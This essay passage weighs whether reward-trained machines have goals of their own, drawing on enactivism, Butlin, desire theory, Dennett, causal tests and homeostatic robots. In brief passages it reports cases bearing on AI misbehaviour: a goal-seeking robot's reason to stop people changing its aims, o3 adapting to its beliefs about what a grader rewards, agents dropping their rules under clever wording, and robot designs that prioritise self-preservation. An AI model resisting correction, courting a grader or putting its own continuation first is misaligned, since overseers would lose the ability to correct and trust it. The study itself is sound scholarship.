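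4. The only other standard that applies to it is the reward, which its designer chose.
5. So nothing is good or bad for the reward learner except by the designer's stipulation.

One rewarded attempt raised the litter robot's probability of picking up litter from 0.5 to 0.62. If the designer changes the reward from 1 to −1, the same learning rule lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.38. After enough attempts, the robot drives past nearly all the litter it sees. Its motors, battery and program work as well as before, and it has lost nothing it needed. If we reversed a bacterium's response to sucrose, it would swim away from its food and might starve.

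The example supports the third premise, but less strongly if the robot has already learned to pick up litter. As Pope pointed out about Turner's trash robot, a system that aims at tidiness has a reason to stop people from changing its aims. Reversing the reward would be a serious loss by the standard of that aim. An enactivist can reply that less litter would be collected but the robot itself would lose nothing. This reply assumes that the aim isn't the robot's own, which is what the argument is meant to establish.

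The argument therefore depends mostly on the second premise, which enactivists don't claim to have proved. In another footnote, Froese and Ziemke concede that the link between a precarious existence and a meaningful perspective isn't logically necessary, and they think we should judge it by how coherent a theory it makes possible. That is a fair way to defend a theory of life and mind, but someone who thinks a goal is any stable aim that guides planning can reject the premise without contradicting any fact about organisms or robots.

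### What would an artificial system need?

Froese and Ziemke criticize embodied AI, which builds robots that learn by acting in the physical world. Its supporters had hoped that a body with sensors and motors would make things meaningful to the robot. The field's design principles include giving robots a "value" system, which provides feedback on their actions much as a reward does.

Froese and Ziemke don't think adding a value system gives a robot goals of its own. They discuss a robot with two extra inputs, labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs have a real function, because without them the robot would behave differently. But we could swap the labels, or call the inputs "red" and "blue", and the robot would work the same way. For Froese and Ziemke, calling the robot thirsty is at best a metaphor, and the value system only makes the rule that connects its sensors to its motors more complicated.

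Enactivists say that to have goals of its own, an artificial agent would need adaptivity and constitutive autonomy, meaning that the system's own processes produce and maintain it as an individual. The engineer's job would therefore be to create conditions in which a system could develop its own standards, without writing those standards into it.

Froese and Ziemke say that building artificial agents with a full metabolism is impractical and perhaps impossible, but they leave open whether metabolism is the only way to meet the requirements. Barandiaran and colleagues say that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, since a self-sustaining network could also consist of patterns of brain activity or social habits. The enactivist argument therefore doesn't rule out artificial agents in principle, although a reward for keeping a machine in working order might not be enough to create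 one.

### Organisms, algorithms and language models

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman concluded in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022) that general intelligence isn't possible within the current algorithmic approach to AI. Their argument concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that an environment presents to a particular organism. No list of an object's uses can be complete, because they depend on what somebody is trying to do and what else is around. A screwdriver, for example, can turn a screw, open a tin of paint or wedge a door. Roli and colleagues argue that an algorithm works within a set of possibilities that its designers defined in advance, so it can't discover truly new affordances as organisms do.

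Jaeger extended the comparison in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2024), arguing that organisms make themselves and can therefore set their own goals, whereas an algorithm gets both its environment and its target from someone else. Computers also keep software separate from hardware as far as possible, a division organisms lack. Organisms live in what he calls a "large world", where most problems are poorly defined, while algorithms work in a "small world" of well-defined problems.

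The claims about goals are much stronger than the claims about ability. The XLand agent that threw objects around until a slab became a ramp had found a use for slabs that nobody had listed or taught it. Roli and colleagues could reply that the program fixed the physics and the available actions beforehand, so the ramp was always among the possibilities, but physics and anatomy also limit what an animal can do with a stick. If a use counts as new for the animal because nobody had described it, the ramp seems to count too. But a machine might find many new uses for things and still have no goals in Jaeger's sense.

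In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Barandiaran and Almendros applied the three conditions for agency to large language models. They concluded that a model isn't an individual in the required sense, because its activity neither produces nor directly affects the model itself. In their view, it also doesn't generate its own norms, and it only partly meets the asymmetry condition, since it isn't the lasting source of its interactions. They call it a "library-that-talks" but accept that it can take part in tasks that people have given a purpose.

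The enactivists' point that a model's activity doesn't affect it holds for a model with fixed weights that answers a question and stops. During reinforcement learning, though, a model's responses change its weights, so the model is partly a product of its own activity. This still doesn't satisfy the enactivists, because the computer stores bad weights as reliably as good ones, so the model's responses don't affect whether it continues to exist.

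### Evolution set animals' rewards too

A defender of reward learning can reply that no animal chose its rewards either. A squirrel didn't decide that hunger would be unpleasant or that nuts would taste good. Natural selection gave it a brain that responds in these ways, because its ancestors with such brains left more offspring. If a reward from a designer can't give a robot a goal of its own, it isn't obvious why a reward from evolution should give a squirrel one.

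David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated this process in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Their simulated creatures lived among plants they could eat and predators they had to avoid. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One rated the creature's current situation and stayed the same throughout its life. The other chose actions and learned from changes in the ratings, which served as its reward. Nobody specified which situations should get high ratings. Creatures that collected enough energy could reproduce, with some mutation, and those that ran out of energy died. Populations that both learned and evolved generally lasted longer than populations that did only one.

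In *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009), Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto asked which rewards evolution would favour. They distinguished an agent's reward, which it learns from during its life, from its fitness, which measures how well its whole life went. They used a computer to test many reward functions, letting agents live and learn with each, and looked for the one that led to the highest average fitness.

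In one of their experiments, an agent lived on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and its thirst kept returning. Fitness depended only on how often the agent wasn't hungry, but agents rewarded for that alone did worse than agents that, when hungry, got a lower reward if they were also thirsty. Drinking didn't add to fitness directly, but an agent that learned to drink could eat more often.

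In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward functions led the agent to open them anyway, so it already knew how to get the food when it appeared.

These experiments show how an animal could come to enjoy an activity with no immediate benefit, such as play. They also make the designer and evolution look very similar, since both select a reward for its results, and the agent then learns from a signal it had no part in choosing.

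Ackley and Littman's simulation is a further problem for the enactivist argument as stated, because the fourth premise says that the designer chose the reward, and in the simulation no designer did. If a designer's choice were all that kept a reward from being the agent's own goal, the simulated creatures would have goals of their own. Most enactivists would deny this, because the creatures die only in the sense that the program deletes them when a number called energy reaches zero. So their underlying objection must be that the system itself has nothing at stake in the reward, however the reward was selected.

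### History and present organisation

Enactivists can answer the evolution objection by separating how a norm arose from what makes it a norm now. Evolution explains why the squirrel has its particular digestive system and drives, but nuts are good for the squirrel today because its body will break down without energy. If a freak accident assembled an exact copy of a squirrel out of loose molecules, the copy would have no evolutionary history, but it would still need to eat.

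The same answer applies to designed organisms. If biologists built a living cell from simple chemicals, sucrose could be good for the cell even though they had designed every part of it. On this view, a reward would not be good for a robot that could ignore it and carry on existing as before, even if the reward had evolved over a million simulated generations.

This is a good answer to the charge that enactivists treat animals and machines inconsistently. A designer's involvement doesn't rule out intrinsic normativity, and natural selection doesn't guarantee it. But the answer explains why food is good for the squirrel, which isn't quite the same as explaining why the squirrel pursues it. Water is good for an oak, but few of us would say the oak has the goal of drinking.

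What an animal finds rewarding can also differ from what it needs. In 1965, the psychologists Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for electrical stimulation of the brain. Some of the rats spent so much of the hour on the stimulation that they starved. We can conclude from present self-maintenance that this was bad for the rats, but not what they were pursuing. To find that out, we have to look at how reward affected their behaviour.

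### Animals that act against their own survival

Octopuses are a harder case for enactivists than the rats, which they could dismiss as healthy animals that an experimenter had interfered with. In many octopus species, the female stops eating while she guards her eggs and dies around the time they hatch. Jerome Wodinsky reported in 1977 that when he removed two small glands near the eyes of females that had laid eggs, they abandoned the eggs, began feeding again and lived much longer.

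An octopus guarding her eggs seems to be pursuing her own goal as much as a squirrel ever does. But if her norms come from maintaining herself, then guarding the eggs until she dies is a failure, and Wodinsky corrected it by removing her optic glands. The glands even resemble the fixed subsystems that Barandiaran and colleagues class as external constraints, because their secretions suppress feeding while her body wastes away. Applied strictly, the theory implies that evolution imposes brooding on her, just as a designer imposes a reward on a robot.

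Enactivists can accept standards other than survival. Weber and Varela quote Jonas's remark that "the survival standard itself is inadequate for the evaluation of life", since life would be a poor choice if lasting were all that mattered, given that a stone outlasts any animal. For Jonas, what matters is the way of being that an organism continues. Barandiaran and colleagues similarly allow norms to come from self-sustaining psychological and social forms of life. This plausibly explains why a hunger striker risks her body to remain the person her convictions have made her.

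The appeal to habit works less well for the octopus, which broods only once and so can't be preserving a habit. Cristian Saborido, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno, who support the organisational approach, suggested in 2011 that the self-maintaining system can extend across generations. On their view, reproduction helps maintain an organisation that includes parent and offspring, and guarding the eggs meets a norm of that larger system.

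This explains brooding but weakens the answer about evolution. The norm now belongs to a system that outlives the octopus, and her death serves that system. Enactivists would have to explain why a norm from her lineage is her own when a norm from a robot's designer isn't the robot's own.

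## Do other theories of agency accept reward learning as enough for having goals?

Many philosophers and computer scientists think a system can have goals without being alive or having anything to lose, but they disagree about what it needs instead. The CoinRun player is a good case for comparing their views. Researchers rewarded it for collecting coins during training, but afterward it ran past coins to the end of the level.

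### Learning what pays off later

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), the philosopher Patrick Butlin argued that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. He had set out detailed conditions in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), starting from the work of Fred Dretske, who held that an action is behaviour governed by thought.

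Suppose a bird tries a red pellet, likes it, and learns to peck at red pellets. Its visual system already entered a certain state whenever red pellets were in view, and learning connected that state to pecking because of this correlation. According to Dretske, the bird now acts on the thought that there is a red pellet in front of it. A thermostat also has an internal state that correlates with cold and turns on the heating, but the manufacturer made that connection, so in his view the thermostat doesn't act.

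Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned to answer "panda" because one of its internal patterns went with pictures of pandas. It therefore meets the conditions, but it doesn't seem to pursue anything. Butlin proposes that a system is an agent if and only if:

- it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, as a result of a process that includes learning
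- that process is sensitive to how outputs affect later inputs, and its function is to promote a certain kind of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

Suppose a game offers a gem worth 1 point, which ends the game, and a ladder that leads to a chest worth 10. Climbing the ladder earns no points. Q-learning estimates how much reward will follow each action. The estimates start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its new target. When the player first opens the chest, the estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time the player climbs the ladder, the target for climbing is 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. This is more than the gem is worth, so the player will prefer the ladder because of what it leads to.

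DQN, DeepMind's 2015 Atari player, learns in this way and meets both conditions. Programs that learn a model of their environment and use it to look ahead also qualify, as do programs that play many complete games and average the reward that followed each action. A program that learns which slot machine pays best doesn't qualify, because pulling a lever leaves its situation unchanged. A route planner that works from a map its programmer supplied doesn't qualify either, because it doesn't learn.

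Butlin adds in the 2023 paper that learners which look ahead with a model can reasonably be said to act for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that agency itself requires a similar ability to model what would happen if the agent acted in various ways. DQN has no such model. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) defends players like DQN by comparing them with people, who often act from habit and are still capable of intent. The comparison is imperfect, as the paper recognises, because people can also deliberate, while a typical reinforcement learner only looks up what to do.

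On Butlin's account, the CoinRun player still has a goal after training stops, because its moves still result from the right kind of learning. The goal seems to be reward, so when the player runs past a coin, it fails by its own standard. This result is attractive because a bird that learned to eat red pellets also makes a mistake when it swallows a red bead.

The hardest case for Butlin is a program that imitates an agent. Suppose engineers record every move of a reward-trained player and train a second program to copy them by showing it the correct move each time. The two programs could behave identically in every game, but Butlin says only the first is an agent, because the second never learned from the consequences of its own moves. He also accepts that an exact copy of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first.

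Enactivists would say nearly the opposite, since a copy of a squirrel that formed by chance would need food as soon as it existed. Butlin doesn't argue against them, but sets aside theories that focus on living things. He borrows another idea from the philosophy of biology, that a heart's function is to pump because pumping is why hearts persisted. History explains why the CoinRun player runs right, but it is less obvious that history should decide whether the player has a goal now, when no test of its present behaviour could distinguish it from a mimic.

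### Does a learning system want what it treats as a reward?

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed the reward theory of desire in 2004, and he and Nomy Arpaly developed it in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On this theory, desiring something for its own sake consists in your reward system treating it as a reward. In people and many other animals, this system uses dopamine. If the thought that your sister is happy tends to produce the signal your brain learns from, you desire her happiness.

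Most theories define desire by the urge to act or by feelings such as pleasure. According to a review of *In Praise of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Arpaly and Schroeder consider neither essential. Desires usually cause both, just as infections usually cause fevers, but you can also want it to have rained on your garden last week, even though you can't do anything about it now. The theory's main attraction is that one brain state explains why desire affects action, feeling, attention and learning.

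The theory seems to apply to very simple machines. Suppose the litter robot detects when it has picked something up and sends its learning rule a reward of 1. It then has a tiny reward system that treats picked-up litter as a reward. If that is enough for desire, a robot with a single adjustable weight desires to pick up litter.

The case is stranger if the designer changes the reward to −1 after two rewarded pick-ups. The robot's reward system now treats picking up litter as a punishment, so the robot is averse to it. But the robot will still pick up the next piece with a probability of 0.71, because its weight hasn't changed yet. This isn't absurd, since people also carry on with habits they have come to dislike, but it attributes a lot of psychology to one number.

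The obvious objection is that this theory attributes desires to too many things. Schroeder argues in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) that reinforcement learning theory reveals what reward is, and that because a reward consists in getting something one desires, the theory also reveals what desire is. A reviewer of the book replied that "reward" has two meanings in this argument. In ordinary speech, rewards are things people deserve or have consciously worked for, and they change what people do because people expect more of the same. The litter robot does not deserve its reward, consciously work for it, or change its behavior because it expects more.

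Schroeder can answer that ordinary words often refer to things whose nature people discover later, as "water" did before chemistry. This is a reasonable defence of the theory for humans. But if scientists learned what desire is by studying brains, where reward also affects feeling and attention, they would still have to decide whether a learning rule without those effects is the same kind of thing.

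The theory also gives no clear answer about what the CoinRun player desires. The game program calculated the reward, so the player could receive reward without recognising a coin. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) identifies desire with the reward system's prediction that something will be rewarding. The player's critic predicted the most reward just in front of the end wall, regardless of the coin, so under this version the player would have desired to reach the wall. Once training stopped, the critic no longer influenced the player's moves, and it is doubtful under either version that the frozen player desired anything.

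### Dennett's intentional stance

Daniel Dennett's approach starts from prediction. As Abel and colleagues summarise it, we can predict a system from its physical properties (the physical stance), from what its designer built it to do (the design stance), or from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it (the intentional stance).

For the CoinRun player, the physical stance would mean calculating the effect of every weight. From the design stance, we would expect the player to get the coin, because the researchers trained it to, and we would be wrong whenever the coin wasn't on the right. If we assume the player wants to reach the right-hand end, we can predict roughly what it will do in thousands of levels it has never seen. By contrast, saying that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees adds nothing to saying that it turns on below 20 degrees.

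Philosophers call views of this type interpretationist. They have the advantage of explaining how we can know what other people want without looking inside their heads. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that on such views even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, and that having them requires neither consciousness nor intelligence.

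A rock that happens to block a pipe is a difficult case for Dennett's approach. We could describe the rock as wanting to stop the water, and that description would always predict its behavior correctly. Dennett could reply that the description is no more useful than "there is a rock in the pipe". But that reply depends on what we find useful, and it would be better to have a test that the rock fails regardless.

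### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a test for agency by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock in a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intends only 75% of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. If it heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it heads left. If the experimenters instead put the cheese on the left 90% of the time and give the mouse a chance to learn this, the two chances swap, so a mouse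 that is after cheese will start heading left.

A further experiment tests whether the mouse cares about its position as an end or as a means. The experimenters make the cheese appear at random, regardless of where the mouse goes, and then change how slippery the ice is. If the mouse no longer adjusts to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

To test whether a thermostat is an agent, we could replace its heater with a cooler. When the room gets too cold, the thermostat turns the cooler on and makes the room even colder. Since the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent.

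The CoinRun player is similar. If researchers swapped its controls, so that the button for moving right moved it left, the frozen player would presumably keep pressing the same button and end up against the left wall. If they resumed training, the reward would gradually shift it to the other button. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the training process of a typical reinforcement learner is an agent, but that the policy it produces generally isn't. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

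However, people have to redesign the thermostat, whereas a learning algorithm can adapt the player without anyone's help, so it is more natural to attribute the player's adaptation to the artificial system. Some systems even adapt without further training. DeepMind's AdA experimented with unfamiliar rules while its weights stayed fixed, and it could probably pass the test on its own for the sort of change it had learned to detect.

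The test's most uncomfortable result is that a player can stop being an agent when its learning is switched off, even if its next thousand moves are the same as they would have been otherwise. Kenton and colleagues have to distinguish between players that behave alike now by how they would learn later, whereas Butlin has to distinguish between such programs by how they learned in the past.

### Does the answer depend on the observer?

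Kenton and colleagues grant that their results depend on which variables the experimenter includes in the model. They show this with a learner made up of an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts the reward for each one. In a detailed model, these are two agents. The actor tries to choose actions that the critic rates highly, and the critic tries to predict reward accurately. A coarser model that leaves out the critic has only one agent, whose goal is reward.

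Abel and colleagues cite this dependence to argue that agency is always relative to a frame. A frame specifies a boundary around the system, variables for tracing where its actions come from, a standard for what counts as really pursuing a goal, and a rule for which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

The rule about adaptation explains much of the disagreement over the frozen player. We can describe the player as constantly adapting, because it jumps when there is an obstacle and runs when there isn't, or as never adapting, because it follows the same policy throughout. Abel and colleagues point out that the same is true of any policy.

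Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument supports. A car's speed also depends on a frame of reference, but two people who measure it relative to the road should get the same answer. Likewise, once we decide to ask whether the player would change its policy if its controls were swapped, the answer depends on the player. Some frames may also be better than others for a given purpose, and Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose.

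### Language models trained with reward

A language model that has only learned to predict text isn't an agent under Butlin's conditions. During training, its guess about the next word doesn't affect what text it sees next, so it can't learn to choose words based on their consequences.

Training with reward can change this. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, each token the model produced became part of the input for the next, and the reward depended on the final answer. Writing "wait" brought no reward in itself, but it could lead to a corrected answer. R1-Zero therefore seems to meet Butlin's conditions within a single response. But DeepSeek rewarded each response separately, so the training didn't reward the model for choosing words for their effect several turns later in a conversation.

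Højmark and colleagues ran an experiment on OpenAI's o3 that resembles the causal test. Copies of the model with different beliefs about what the grader rewards behaved differently, so o3 adapted to the consequences it expected, although it needed extra training to acquire those beliefs. In principle, the mouse experiment also suggests how to test whether o3 values the grader's approval for its own sake. Researchers could make the approval useless for getting anything else and see whether the model still seeks it.

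Philosophers disagree about whether looking inside such models would help. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) divide the question of whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions into one about internal representations and one about dispositions to act. They use research on models' internal activity to argue that the models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) consider attempts to match internal features to beliefs and desires too fragile, and want researchers to start from behaviour. For goals in particular, starting from behaviour seems better, because a system could represent coins without having the goal of getting them.

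Language models' goals may also be too unstable to be worth attributing. Perrier and Bennett (2025) argue in *Position* that we shouldn't treat agents built on these models as normal agents with coherent goals, because they inherit the models' unpredictability, including their tendency to make things up and abandon their rules when a user words a request cleverly. This is a serious problem for an interpretationist, because a goal that changes with the wording of a request is of little use for predicting what an agent will do. It matters less on Butlin's account, where the goal comes from the model's training.

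### Is this a dispute about the player or about the word "goal"?

The accounts give these answers for the CoinRun player after its training has stopped:

| Account | Does the frozen player have a goal? | Which goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Butlin | Yes, because of how it learned | Reward |
| Reward theory of desire | Probably not, since it no longer learns | During training, perhaps the coin |
| Pober's revised theory | Probably not, for the same reason | During training, the end wall |
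| Intentional stance | Yes, if this is the most useful description | The right-hand end of the level |
| Kenton and colleagues | No, but the player and its training process together do | Reward |
| Abel and colleagues | It depends on the frame | It depends on the frame |
| Enactivism | No | None |

Supporters of all these accounts could agree on every fact about the player, including that its reward came from coins, that its weights no longer change, that it runs to the right, and that it loses nothing it needs when it misses a coin. They would still disagree about whether it has a goal, so at least for this player, the dispute is about what the word "goal" means.

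Some of the dispute about o3 is factual. Nobody yet knows whether the model seeks approval for its own sake, or how far its behaviour depends on the grader outside the tests researchers have run. Further experiments could answer these questions regardless of how we define a goal.

Butlin says that people use "goal" in several ways, and that he isn't trying to describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind. In *Agency*, Pacherie (2026) thinks philosophers have made simpler kinds of agency hard to describe by starting from human intentional action. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on the Brains Blog, similarly distinguishes goals from desires that involve feeling, and says many philosophers conflate the two.

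The choice of meaning still matters, because each is useful for something different. To guess where the CoinRun player will go next, we should treat it as wanting to reach the right-hand end. To predict what more training would do to it, we need to know what gives it reward, and to explain why it runs right, we need to know its history. But we could know all of this without knowing whether missing a coin is bad for the player. Butlin also treats that as a separate question. In his 2026 talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, he asked what a system would need, in addition to consciousness, for its experiences to feel good or bad.

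## Would a reward for keeping itself in working order be the agent's own?

Enactivists object that a reward learner loses nothing it needs when its reward falls. One response is to reward a machine for keeping itself in working order, so that a lower reward means its condition has worsened. One neuroscientific theory of animal reward works this way.

### Reward as a fall in need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from homeostasis, the regulation of conditions inside the body such as temperature and blood sugar. Each condition has a set point, which is its ideal level. The drive, D, measures how far the body is from all its set points together. If condition i has level hᵢ and set point hᵢ*, then

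D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here H stands for all the levels, and n and m are constants that determine how quickly the drive grows. If an outcome changes the levels by K, its reward is the fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an animal regulates only its energy, which has a set point of 10. If n is 4 and m is 2, the drive is the squared distance from 10. The value of two units of food then depends on how much energy the animal already has:

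| Energy before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

This definition helps answer the charge that reward maximisation is circular. As Keramati and Gutkin point out, theories of conditioning tend to say that animals seek reward and then define reward as what animals seek. A physiologist can measure an animal's blood sugar without knowing what it will choose, so a theory that ties reward to blood sugar could turn out to be wrong.

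### Why the proof needs discounting

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is the same as staying close to the set point, provided the discount factor γ is below 1. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. The return is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal can't change its starting drive, D₀, so it can raise its return only by lowering the later drives. The proof compares routes that all end at the set point.

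Without discounting, the return is the first drive minus the last. Suppose two animals start with an energy of 4. One eats enough to reach 10 on the first step and stays there. The other starves until its energy is 1, recovers to 4, and reaches 10 on the third step. Both get an undiscounted return of 36. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first animal still gets 36, but the second gets −45 + (0.9 × 45) + (0.81 × 36) = 24.66.

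Keramati and Gutkin offer this as a reason animals discount future rewards. But the result depends on defining reward as a fall in drive. If the reward at each step were the negative of the current drive, the second animal would do worse even without discounting. So the proof shows that their definition of reward requires discounting, but not that keeping a body stable requires it.

### What the theory explains about animals

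When the constants satisfy n > m > 1, the theory fits several well-known findings. Animals work harder for food when the portions are larger or they are hungrier, and they tend to avoid risk. At an energy of 4, two units of food for certain are worth 20, while an even chance of four units or nothing is worth only 16 on average.

A strong need also makes other rewards less valuable. At an energy of 8, two units of food are worth 4 if the animal isn't thirsty. If its water is 6 units short, the same food is worth √(2⁴ + 6⁴) − √(6⁴), or about 0.2. The combined reward that Dulberg and colleagues gave their single network had the same property.

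The theory can also explain why animals act before anything is wrong. In one experiment, researchers gave rats a distinctive cue each day, followed by an injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the researchers gave only the cue, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had apparently learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent learned to do the same, because warming up early kept its temperature closer to the set point afterwards.

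Thirsty animals will work for water they can drink, but not for water delivered straight to their stomachs through a tube. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain uses the taste and feel of food or drink in the mouth to estimate what it will do for the body, then calculates reward from that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, an animal can find something rewarding that meets no need, such as saccharin, which has no calories.

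To explain overeating, they add a bonus for very palatable food that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 5, eating two units of food when already at the set point is worth −4 + 5 = 1, so the animal keeps eating. This fits the behaviour, but the reward for these foods no longer measures need.

Most of these results are simulations of known findings. Later work has compared the theory with brain activity. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* uses it to explain how the dopamine response varies with an animal's appetite for salt. Keramati and Gutkin say they don't yet know how to extend the theory to rewards with no regulatory system behind them, such as company or novelty. They also accept that animals sometimes give up their own stability for their young, as the brooding octopus does.

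### Robots with something to lose

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio applied homeostasis to robots. They noted that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals but don't ask "whose goals?" In their view, an intelligent agent should have an overarching goal of its own, to preserve itself.

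Man and Damasio propose making robots easier to damage. A metal robot whose owner keeps it charged and repaired has little reason to monitor its own condition. A robot with a soft skin full of sensors could detect and repair a cut that threatened the parts underneath. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expect that "basic goals and values would be organically discovered, rather than being extrinsically designed".

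Some of the agent's goals would seem to be its own, but not the most basic one. A soft robot might learn to avoid rose bushes without anyone telling it about thorns. But its designers would still have chosen its materials and sensors, and decided that it should treat damage as bad.

Man and Damasio hope that such robots would have something equivalent to feelings, though their proposal doesn't depend on it. In a passage quoted by Nerdist, they say the robots might benefit from "acting as if they have feeling".

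### What researchers have built since

Much of the later work uses simulated bodies or no body at all. *Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) describes a software agent whose "discomfort" is half the squared distance between its internal state and a set point. One part of that state is a number called stress, and the agent learns faster when it is high. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) discusses robots whose main reward comes from estimates of their own internal state, so they prioritize staying in operation.

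In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) studied whether agents of this kind would look after each other. In their simplest simulation, two agents each have an energy level that is either high or low. A high level has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step. One agent, the Possessor, has all the food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its Partner. The run ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

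A Possessor whose reward depended only on its own energy rarely passed any food, even when it could observe its Partner's level. It learned to share after the researchers added half of the Partner's drive to its own:

D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

Man and Damasio had argued that robots with feelings needn't be dangerous to people if they also had empathy. In this simulation, empathy didn't follow from the Possessor's own needs, so the researchers had to write it into the drive, much as a designer writes any other reward.

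In another of their simulations, an agent can't move once its energy falls below a certain level, so it depends on its partner to feed it. Yoshida and Man call an agent vulnerable if its condition affects its ability to look after itself. Most reinforcement learning agents aren't vulnerable in this sense, because their sensors and motors work equally well however badly they are doing.

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, including Damasio, want to go further in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025). They suggest simulating agents whose sight gets less precise as damage builds up, whose motors weaken, and whose policies deteriorate unless they do something about it. By their definition, an agent is mortal only if it can enter a state from which it can't recover and no reset will rescue it. The usual "game over" doesn't meet this definition, because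 the simulator then resets everything and the agent tries again.

### Stored numbers and failing bodies

To an enactivist, a simulated energy level is much like the inputs labelled hunger and thirst that Froese and Ziemke criticised. Suppose the level is 4 and an engineer changes it to 10. The agent's drive falls from 36 to 0, so it gets a reward of 36 without eating anything. If she changes the level back to 4, the program still runs just as well. Changing a number wouldn't keep a starving squirrel alive, because its body is running out of fuel.

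The same problem affects an argument that Keramati and Gutkin make about death. An animal can't learn to avoid fatal states by trying them, so they simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and learned which way to move. None got more than 61 units away in 1,500 trials. This shows that such a learner is unlikely to drift very far, but an agent that did would not have died. If 50 units were fatal to an animal, it might not live long enough to learn.

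Their formula also rewards an agent for being near its set point, which isn't the same as continuing to exist. Suppose an agent is at its set point of 10, with a drive of 0. If it carries on, its energy will sometimes fall to 9 and then return to 10, which is worth −1 + (0.9 × 1) = −0.1. If somebody switches it off and its rewards stop, it gets 0, which is slightly better. The Possessor's drive didn't count the end of a run as a loss either. A penalty for ending the run would have given it a selfish reason to feed its Partner, but then the researchers would have decided for it that carrying on was good.

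A physical battery is harder to dismiss than a stored number, because typing in 10 doesn't charge it. But someone can charge a flat battery a year later, and the robot will carry on with the same parts and the same program. A squirrel that goes without food uses up its own body and then decays.

A soft robot can be permanently damaged, which makes it more like the squirrel. But fragility alone doesn't make a system precarious in the enactivists' sense. A balloon can burst, but it does nothing to keep itself inflated. A robot that only detects cuts and avoids thorns protects its skin but doesn't make it.

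An engineer's ability to restore a robot from a back-up doesn't prove that the robot had nothing to lose, since a patient whose heart stops is in danger even if a doctor can restart it. Christov-Moore and colleagues similarly say that what matters is whether the agent itself can recover, even if somebody else could repair it. An enactivist would do better to ask whether the robot's own activity had been keeping it in working order before it failed.

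### Di Paolo's doubt about built-in homeostasis

Ezequiel Di Paolo, who added adaptivity to the enactivist account, experimented with homeostatic robots long before Man and Damasio's proposal. In 2000 he described simulated robots that an evolutionary algorithm had selected for moving towards light. Each robot's neurons had a range of normal activity, and when a neuron's activity left this range, its connections began to change. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, so that they turned away from the light. This disturbed their neurons, and after a long period of change some of the robots learned to approach the light again.

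These robots recovered from a problem they had not met during their evolution. But in 2003, Di Paolo doubted that designing homeostasis into a robot was enough to give it purposes of its own. The neurons had to stay within their range, but a different robot's neurons could have been just as stable while it sat in the dark. Selection had made light matter to these robots, even though their continued existence didn't depend on light.

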